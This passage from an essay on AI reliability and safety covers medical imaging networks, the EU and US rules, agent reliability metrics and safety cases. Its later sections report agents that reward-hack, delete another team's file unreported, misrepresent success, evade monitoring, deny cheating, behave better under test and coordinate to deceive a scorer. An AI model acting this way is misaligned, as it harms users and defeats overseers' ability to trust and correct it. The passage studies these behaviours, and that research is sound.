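- Expert knowledge covers the judgements of specialists in the field.

Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency can't replace this evidence. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second, and a third program that explained the second would raise the same problem. This is a good argument against accepting explanations untested, but it doesn't show that they are useless, since researchers can test an explanation by changing the input and rerunning the network. The argument also doesn't apply to programs that need no separate explanation, such as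 the fever rule.

Durán and Jongsma first say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but they later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque program is reliable. They don't explain how these claims fit together, so the theory supports separating reliability from transparency less firmly than it first appears to.

They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could accept the warning and put safety first, so the program's reliability doesn't settle which group is right. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that some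 of these arguments are compelling but that there are still reasons for fear.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe hospital

Leveson (2011) writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", and treats safety as a property of a whole system, not of its parts. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, an article by an engineer with more than 30 years in the reliability field, quotes the passage and agrees that an operation can be reliable and unsafe, or safe and unreliable, but says the two are still correlated, though not directly.

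Suppose the X-ray network correctly labels a patient "no pneumonia", and the hospital's scheduling software moves everyone with that label to the end of the queue. The patient has a collapsed lung and waits for hours. Both programs met their specifications. Explaining or predicting the network's answer would not have revealed the danger, because the answer was right. Conversely, a program that refers every patient to a doctor is useless for diagnosis but safe, as long as there are enough doctors.

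A system's reliability also depends on the people who use it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when researchers tested them alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual resources. Some participants gave the model incomplete information, and some didn't follow its good advice.

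A randomised trial can show that patients do better when doctors use a network, even if nobody can explain how the network works. As Mukundan and colleagues point out, though, the result applies to the combination of network, doctors and working practices in the trial. It doesn't show that the network would be safe on its own, because doctors may have corrected its mistakes.

### What a test record assumes

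Two networks could give the same correct answers for all 10,000 test patients, even if one relied on cloudy patches in the lungs and the other on the word "portable", which appears on the X-rays of patients who were too ill to leave their beds. If the hospital started using portable machines for everybody, only the second network would fail. The hospital couldn't tell from the test results which network it had bought.

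*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024) argues that any claim that a network will be reliable depends on assumptions as well as on its test record. This is because infinitely many models fit any set of data but make different predictions for new cases.

Scorzato describes assessing reliability in two steps. An assessor first chooses a class of alternative models worth taking seriously, then calculates how uncertain the predictions are, given those alternatives. Specialists largely agree on the alternatives to an established scientific theory, but the alternatives to a deep network are harder to settle. The network's behaviour may depend on its starting parameters and other details of training, and nobody knows which details matter.

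For this reason, Scorzato ties interpretability to the simplicity of a model's assumptions, meaning everything someone would need to know to reproduce its results. A model can then be interpretable even if nobody can follow its calculations. For example, computers carry out millions of operations to derive predictions from a physical theory, but a few equations determine all those operations. A deep network has no such short summary, so its full list of assumptions may include billions of parameters. Scorzato concludes that the less interpretable a model is, the less plausible any assessment of its reliability is.

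One reply to Scorzato's argument comes from ordinary statistics. Suppose a hospital draws 10,000 X-rays at random from a backlog of 200,000, has doctors check the network's readings, and finds ten errors. It can then be 95% confident that the error rate for the whole backlog is between about 5 and 18 in 10,000, whatever the network relies on. Random sampling justifies this estimate, a role Scorzato gives to knowledge of the model. But the estimate doesn't cover next year's patients, who were not in the backlog, so Scorzato's argument has force there.

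Even a model with simple assumptions needs to be tested. Scorzato notes that scientists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before discovering that they do not always hold. Some opaque networks don't need an assessment of this kind. If a network proposes new drugs and a laboratory tests each one, the laboratory's results show whether the drugs work. Scorzato's argument is about how confident anyone can be in a network's reliability under new conditions, and it doesn't show that an opaque network will be unreliable there.

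### Knowing where a network is safe

Zhou and colleagues argue in *Predictable artificial intelligence* that people can deploy a system safely only if they know in advance where it will be safe. Hernández-Orallo, one of Zhou's co-authors, says in *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo* (with Steffen) that people can't trust a system if they can't anticipate where it will succeed or fail. He considers too much trust worse than too little, because people who trust a system too much rely on it for things it does badly.

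Hernández-Orallo gives the example of a person who can add numbers of up to five digits in ten seconds. From this description, one can predict success on a future sum even without knowing which sums will come up. An average score is less useful. Someone who gets every sum of up to five digits right and every longer one wrong will score 90% on a test in which 90% of the sums are short, but 50% if only half are, even though their ability is the same. A user who knew the five-digit limit could have predicted both scores.

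With the fatal-error network, if an assessor could pick out 100 of the 10,000 patients and be sure that all ten errors were among them, doctors could prevent every death by checking 1% of the diagnoses. If they checked 100 patients at random, they would catch, on average, one error in every ten attempts. The false-alarm network doesn't need an assessor, because a second look already corrects its mistakes. The hospital only has to predict that those mistakes will stay rare and mild.

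Zhou and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong if it means that somebody must foresee each mistake, but it is convincing if "where" can mean a whole hospital or type of patient. Even London's proposal to limit networks to tasks they have passed tests for depends on a forecast that future patients will resemble earlier ones. Hernández-Orallo adds that predictions are usually easier to check than explanations. Researchers can check a forecast of a diagnosis once a doctor has confirmed the diagnosis, but they still disagree about how to score a heat map.

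### The pneumonia shortcut as a test case

Zech and colleagues' X-ray network did worse in Indiana than at the two hospital systems that supplied its training data, apparently because it relied partly on recognising where an X-ray was taken. Both sides can cite this case as support.

Those who favour testing stress that the researchers found the problem by trying the network at another hospital. An explanation might have hidden it, because a radiologist who saw a heat map highlighting the lungs would probably have assumed that the network was looking for the same signs as a radiologist. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports a study by Rajpurkar and colleagues that found such maps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, warns that many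 explanation techniques can add uncertainty of their own. Supporters of testing therefore want each hospital to test a network on its own patients before using it, and to repeat the test regularly.

Those who favour explanation can reply that the usual kind of test missed the shortcut. Mukundan and colleagues note that randomly dividing one data set into training and test cases can leave the same shortcut in both. The result from Indiana revealed a problem but not its cause. To find the cause, Zech and colleagues had to suspect that the network was recognising hospitals, and then design experiments to check. Heat maps helped by showing that a network trained to tell the hospitals apart relied heavily on the corners of the image, where technicians often place a metal marker.

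Local tests can also miss a shortcut that rarely causes errors. Suppose the word "portable" causes a network to make an error on one patient in 1,000. A test on 500 local X-rays has a 61% chance of including no such patient. An engineer who already suspects the word can test the network on X-rays that contain it.

Cinà and colleagues add that explanations can spare a hospital a pointless trial, because developers can discard a network that relies on something clinically implausible. This check would have caught the network that relied on the metal marker. Discarding a network is riskier when it relies on a sign that is real but unfamiliar, because doctors have misjudged what is plausible before, as they did with radical mastectomy.

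A related case is the model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. London replies that the mistake would have been to use the model to decide who should get aggressive care, a decision nobody had tested it for. But checking its predictions against actual deaths would have made the model look good. To see the danger, someone had to notice the role of asthma or run a trial of the decision itself.

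In the pneumonia case, testing showed that the network was less accurate elsewhere, which no explanation could have established. The researchers then used a hypothesis about what the network was using to decide which further tests to run and which other hospitals might have the same problem. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly treats opacity as a problem where it may prevent a network from working in new settings or prevent doctors and machines from making good decisions together.

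An assessor would probably not have helped much. If developers had trained it only on results from the two familiar hospital systems, it would have had no examples of the network failing in Indiana. A rule against using the network at hospitals where it had not been tested would have protected patients better.

### Other reasons to want an explanation

Some demands for explanations would remain even if everyone agreed that a network was reliable. Holm discusses a program that recommends removing both breasts of a patient with cancer. A doctor who knows only that the program is very accurate can't tell the patient why this treatment is likely to work better than the alternatives, so they can't properly decide together. Holm's argument is about what doctors owe to patients, and Holm accepts that tested accuracy may be enough for other medical decisions.

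Doctors may also refuse to use a program they don't understand. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that this can justify choosing an interpretable system over a more accurate opaque one. Suppose doctors alone are right 90% of the time and an opaque network is right 99% of the time. If doctors use the network for only half their patients, overall accuracy is 94.5%. An interpretable model that is right 97% of the time would do better if they used it for every patient.

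The calculation depends on doctors using the readable model well. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people who could see a model's formula were sometimes less likely to correct its bad mistakes. A hospital would therefore have to measure how accurate its doctors are with each system, rather than assume that doctors who understand a model will use it better.

### How American and European rules divide the properties

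The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, and the EU's AI Act both treat explainability as separate from reliability. The AI Act is law, and its main technical duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine.

| Property | NIST framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
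| Explainability | "Explainable and interpretable" is one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI | Article 13: users must be able to interpret the output. Article 86: some people affected by a decision can demand an explanation |
| Predictability | Not a separate characteristic, but developers should document how far test results generalise | Not a separate duty, but under Article 13 the instructions must describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy |
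| Reliability | "Valid and reliable" is the base for the other characteristics | Article 15: appropriate accuracy and robustness, with consistent performance over the system's life |
| Safety | "Safe" is a characteristic of its own | Article 9: the provider must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |

NIST describes both accurate but opaque systems and transparent but inaccurate ones as undesirable. By that standard, neither the false-alarm network nor the fever rule is good enough. Mukundan and colleagues note that NIST's accompanying guidance warns about spurious correlations and advises consulting experts in the field, so NIST's idea of validity includes more than a test score.

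Under the EU Act, the fever rule would easily meet Article 13's requirement for interpretable output but fail Article 15, because 60% accuracy is too low for diagnosing pneumonia. The false-alarm network might satisfy both articles. Article 13 requires enough transparency for a hospital to interpret the output and use it properly, which arguably doesn't include explaining what each layer does. The fatal-error network could have the same reported accuracy as the false-alarm network, so its errors would have to be caught through the risk management that Article 9 requires.

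Articles 13 and 15 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

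When a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it still appears to take effect on 2 August 2026. But it covers only systems on the Act's list, and the rules for classing those systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on the right before then.

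Even after that date, a patient whose pneumonia the X-ray network missed probably could not ask for an explanation under Article 86, although someone refused a loan could ask the bank for one. The network would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device, but Article 86 applies only to systems on the Act's own list, which covers few medical uses apart from sorting emergency patients by urgency.

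## How are reliability and safety measured directly?

A company can measure how often and how badly its AI system fails by running the system many times and recording what happens. To support a claim about reliability, the company must also say what counts as a failure and when the claim applies. Engineers classically define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. For example, the company might claim that the X-ray network will miss fewer than one in 100 pneumonia cases next year among adults X-rayed on the hospital's current machines.

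Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operational envelope (the users, inputs and tools it covers) and documented evidence. The evidence is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same, so a new prompt or tool can invalidate old test results. They also warn against counting incidents without recording the number of miles, hours or requests over which they occurred, because a count alone doesn't give a failure rate.

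Reliability and safety are harder to measure for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent may reach the right result in a forbidden way, and nobody can list in advance all the web pages and requests it will encounter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures several kinds of behaviour that engineers look for in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, instead of estimating the classical probability. It presents the result as a working measurement, not a new definition of reliability.

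### Twelve scores for an agent

The Princeton researchers sort their metrics into four groups. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether repeated attempts use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether repeated attempts take the same steps in the same order |
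| Consistency | Resources | How little the cost and time vary between attempts |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data and tools change format, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy when the request is reworded, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the expected calibration error |
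| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and running code. The researchers used the 165 tasks in its validation set. In τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent serves a customer simulated by a program and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

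Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In further runs the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools, or injected faults with a probability of 0.2.

### Consistency

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in 50% scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

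Two agents with the same accuracy can get very different scores. Suppose one agent completes the same 60 of 100 tasks every time, while another has a 60% chance of completing each task. The first scores 1 and the second 0.04. A company can avoid giving the first agent the 40 tasks it can't do, but this wouldn't work for the second, which is equally likely to fail at every task.

With only five runs, the measured scores of inconsistent agents are somewhat too high. An agent that is equally likely to succeed or fail on every run has a true score of 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2, because some tasks will come out mostly right or mostly wrong by luck.

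The other consistency scores concern how an agent works. Suppose it searches, reads, edits and tests on one run, but searches, edits, reads and tests on the next. The mix of actions is identical, so the score for mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the four steps, so the score for order is 0.5. For resources, the researchers divide the standard deviation of each resource's use by its mean, average these ratios and take exp(−average). If each standard deviation is half its mean, the score is 0.61.

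Outcome consistency was low for every model, even the newest. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They took similar kinds of action from run to run but in different orders, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

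Inconsistency also makes it easy to overstate how well an agent will work for customers, because a developer can report the best of five attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five, but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless. They suggest leaving out scores that conflict with the user's purpose.

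### Robustness

Each robustness score is a ratio, capped at 1. If an agent completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% when its tools fail, its fault robustness is 0.75. An agent that drops from 20% to 15% gets the same score, so readers also need the accuracy to interpret the ratio.

Most models scored close to the maximum for handling faults and format changes, though Rabanser and colleagues tested only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. Models handled rewording less well, and its effect varied a lot between them. GPT-4o wrote the reworded versions to resemble what real people type, shortening one full question to "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The newest models generally did modestly better.

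### Confidence counted as reliability

The international standard on AI terminology treats predictability and reliability as separate properties, while Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as part of reliability. They define predictability as an agent's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail. They measure it by asking the agent how confident it is after it has finished a task, which is too late to help a user decide whether to start.

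The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is measured by the Brier metric. An agent can therefore raise its reliability score without failing less often. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and always states 60% confidence, which gives it a Brier metric of 0.76. If it learned to state 100% after every success and 0% after every failure, the metric would rise to 1 and overall reliability by 0.08, but it would still fail on 40% of tasks. The more accurate confidence is valuable, but a buyer who wants fewer failures would mistake the higher score for a lower failure rate.

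The Brier metric is not entirely independent of accuracy, although the researchers describe their metrics that way. An agent that always gives its own success rate as its confidence scores 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time and 0.75 if it succeeds half the time, and this difference comes entirely from accuracy.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones. On tasks like those in GAIA, users can therefore increasingly trust an agent's confidence on average, but they still have trouble using it to identify which tasks the agent failed.

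Errors in a benchmark can distort these measurements too. Calibration looked worse on the full set of τ-bench tasks than on the 26 checked ones. An agent that solves a task correctly and says so will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

### The safety score

To measure safety, a language model reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules. It rates a violation as low, medium or high in severity, which counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If a run contains several violations, only the worst one counts. The score is

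safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity in those runs)

This follows the usual definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity. It also has the usual weakness of an average:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 1% | 4% |
| Severity of each | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Compliance | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Harm | 0 | 0.75 |
| Safety score | 0.99 | 0.99 |

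Agent A might expose a customer's private data once in 100 runs, while Agent B makes four small billing mistakes. Both get the same combined score, though their compliance and harm metrics differ. The combined score also depends on the weights. If a hospital judged a severe violation to be 100 times as bad as a minor one, instead of four times, Agent B would score much better than Agent A.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the other 1%. They instead treat safety as a separate, hard constraint that rules out any decline. The safety score itself can hide rare disasters for the same reason, so a buyer should also ask for the rate of high-severity violations alone.

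On τ-bench, the judge looked for four kinds of violation: making unauthorised changes, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks, and letting a customer get around the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare.

### Small gains in two years

Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability rose only a little, while accuracy rose much faster. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability also improved less than their accuracy.

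The flat trend is weaker evidence than it looks because two of the three robustness scores were already near their maximum. They had little room to rise, and they keep the overall average steady. The finding that outcome consistency is still low doesn't have this problem, and it matters more to anyone who plans to let an agent work unattended.

The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues list. It uses one scaffold for each of its two benchmarks, and a different scaffold could change the results. The safety judge is a language model and can make mistakes. Temperature zero removes one source of variation, so agents that run at higher temperatures may be less reliable than the scores suggest. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and several stronger models had been released by December 2026. The researchers also excluded deliberate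 attacks, and warn that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its user never intended.

### Measuring how often agents cheat

One sign of such a goal is reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks without achieving the task's purpose. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it reports how often 20 models do this. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

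The scenarios take place in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one of them, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
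| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be chance, but differences of a few points are less certain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and the upper end is just below Gemini 4 Neon's score.

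Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so the average doesn't estimate how often an agent will cheat in a particular company's work. That requires data from actual use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresented success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert. These figures cover different agents and a different list of misbehaviours, so they neither confirm nor contradict the tracker's results.

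The tracker's cheating score also counts every cheating run equally, whether the agent took a shortcut or destroyed someone's work. A good score for one hazard is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

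All such figures depend on detecting the cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and therefore builds loopholes into tasks so that a program can record each use of them. This reliably detects use of the planted loopholes, but an agent may still find others. Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor alternative. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Models that recognise a test may also behave better during it than in actual use, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

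A low failure rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of failure over many attempts. According to the tracker, a single attack has a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A widely used system therefore needs failure rates far below 1%, which are difficult to demonstrate.

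### Three divided by n

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at the 95% level, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Each failure raises the price:

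| Failures seen | Upper bound on the rate | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and representative of future use, the system does not change, and the tester recognises every failure. Real tests often do not meet these conditions.

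Repeated runs of one task, for example, are not independent. If an agent ran the 26 checked τ-bench tasks five times each without a violation, treating all 130 runs as independent would give an upper bound of 2.3% on its violation rate. But if the agent either always or never breaks the rules on a given task, the repeats add no information, so there are only 26 independent trials and the bound is about 11%. Agents can also make their runs dependent by communicating. Faisal describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have been isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to deceive the scorer, so their runs were not independent trials.

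The failure must also have been possible in each trial. To show that the X-ray network misses fewer than one in 10,000 cases of pneumonia, a hospital needs 30,000 patients who have pneumonia. If one patient in ten has it, the hospital needs 300,000 X-rays, each with a diagnosis that doctors have confirmed by other means.

Testing alone cannot practically demonstrate much lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the aviation target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Supporting that target by testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. If engineers changed the software during that time, the earlier hours would be weaker evidence because they were flown with a different system.

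Simulation makes trials easier to run, but the bound then applies to the simulator, and someone has to show that the simulator resembles the world. Below a certain failure rate, confidence has to come from something other than counting failures. The statistical methods of Jones and colleagues and of Angell and colleagues reach lower rates with fewer runs by adding assumptions about how the worst cases grow or how an unsafe version of a model relates to the original.

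### Proofs about every input in a range

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a precisely stated property. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs tried, a proof can cover every input in a stated range.

A tiny network with two inputs shows how this works. It answers "pneumonia" if its score is above 0.5, and the score is

max(0, a + b) − max(0, a − b)

Suppose a lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and b between 0.4 and 0.6. A program can use these limits to bound the result of each step in the calculation. The sum a + b lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference a − b between 0.3 and 0.7. The score is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, so the network answers "pneumonia" for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

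The method can fail to prove things that are true. Within this range the score always equals 2b, so it never falls below 0.8. If the threshold were 0.7, the answer would still always be "pneumonia", but the program couldn't prove it because its lower limit is only 0.6. The limit is too low because the program calculates the two parts of the formula separately and ignores that they share the same a. In a network with many layers, the gap between the calculated limit and the true minimum grows. A simple exact method checks every combination of "on" and "off" neurons, but 300 neurons have more than 10⁹⁰ combinations.

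The larger difficulty is stating the property to be proved. Nobody can write down what pneumonia looks like in a form that a proof could use. For the X-ray network, engineers could instead try to prove that no change of up to 1% in the brightness of each pixel alters the diagnosis for a given image. This would rule out invisible alterations that flip the diagnosis, but it would not show that the diagnosis is right, because the network could give the same wrong answer for every altered version of the image.

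For agents, verifying the software around the model is often easier than verifying the model itself. Rabanser and colleagues suggest wrapping a large agent in small components that engineers can check. One of their examples is an airline agent that must not refund more than $500 without a supervisor's approval. A short program can inspect each refund before it is paid, and engineers can prove that the program blocks every unapproved refund above the limit. This guarantee holds whatever the language model does, provided that no refund can bypass the check. But it doesn't ensure that a $300 refund is correct, and the program would allow ten $400 refunds to the same customer unless someone had also limited the total.

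### Safety cases, and where explanations enter them

Test results and proofs each provide only part of the evidence that a system is safe. A safety case combines them in a written argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides this claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each. Pan and colleagues propose a similar document for reliability, which includes the conditions under which the evidence must be renewed.

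Part of a safety case for the X-ray network might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses fewer than 1 in 100 pneumonias here | No misses among 300 local patients with pneumonia | Next year's patients differ |
| It does not depend on the word "portable" | Scores hardly change when engineers erase the word from 300 X-rays | It depends on some other mark of the same machines |
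| Invisible changes to an image do not alter the diagnosis | A proof for each X-ray in a sample | Other X-rays may behave differently |
| Radiologists catch most of its mistakes | A trial that includes known mistakes | Radiologists check less carefully as they come to trust it |
| The hospital will notice if it gets worse | Doctors recheck a random sample every month | The sample is too small to show a slight decline |

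Testing safeguards separately can make it practical to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Suppose the network misses one dangerous pneumonia in 1,000, a nurse's separate check also misses one in 1,000, and the two fail independently. Both would then miss the same case once in a million. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about three million failure-free trials, but studying each safeguard would take far fewer.

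The combined failure rate depends on whether the two safeguards fail independently. If both tend to fail on patients with mild symptoms, the nurse might miss one in ten of the patients the network misses, and the combined rate would be one in 10,000. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, which makes a second copy of a language model a weak check on the first. Multiplying their failure rates would underestimate how often both fail.

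Explanations are evidence for some of the smaller claims in a safety case. Results from the 300 local patients support a forecast about similar patients, but they don't show what will happen when the hospital buys new machines. The experiment with the word "portable" helps because it removes one reason to expect the network to fail on those machines. Explanations can also suggest hazards, as when Zech and colleagues suspected that their network was recognising hospitals. After an accident, explanations can help investigators decide which other patients were at risk.

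An explanation supports a safety case only if someone has tested it against the network. An untested heat map that highlights the lungs adds almost no evidence. Refuting a safety case takes less evidence than supporting one. If erasing one printed word from the images changes the diagnosis of 20 patients, the hospital has found a fault, even if nobody can explain the rest of the network.

A safety case can rely on a monitor that reads a language model's written reasoning. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of its runs and the monitor catches 85% of those runs. Then 0.15% of all runs contain cheating that the monitor misses. The safety case needs evidence that the 85% rate holds for cheating in real use, not just in staged examples. It also needs evidence that the agent still writes out the reasoning the monitor relies on, which newer models do less.

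Pan and colleagues would give reasoning a larger role by making sound reasoning part of what generative AI has to do reliably. They count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and count it as a success when a system notices a gap in its reasoning and refers the case to a person. This standard suits systems whose users act on the reasoning, such as those that give legal advice. It is harder to defend for other systems, because a count of unsound arguments would miss cases where a model writes a sound argument that had no influence on its answer. There would also be little to examine when a model solves a problem correctly while writing hardly anything.

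Evidence from explanations also goes out of date. If the supplier retrains the X-ray network, engineers have to repeat both the accuracy test and the experiment with the word "portable", because the new version may rely on a different shortcut.
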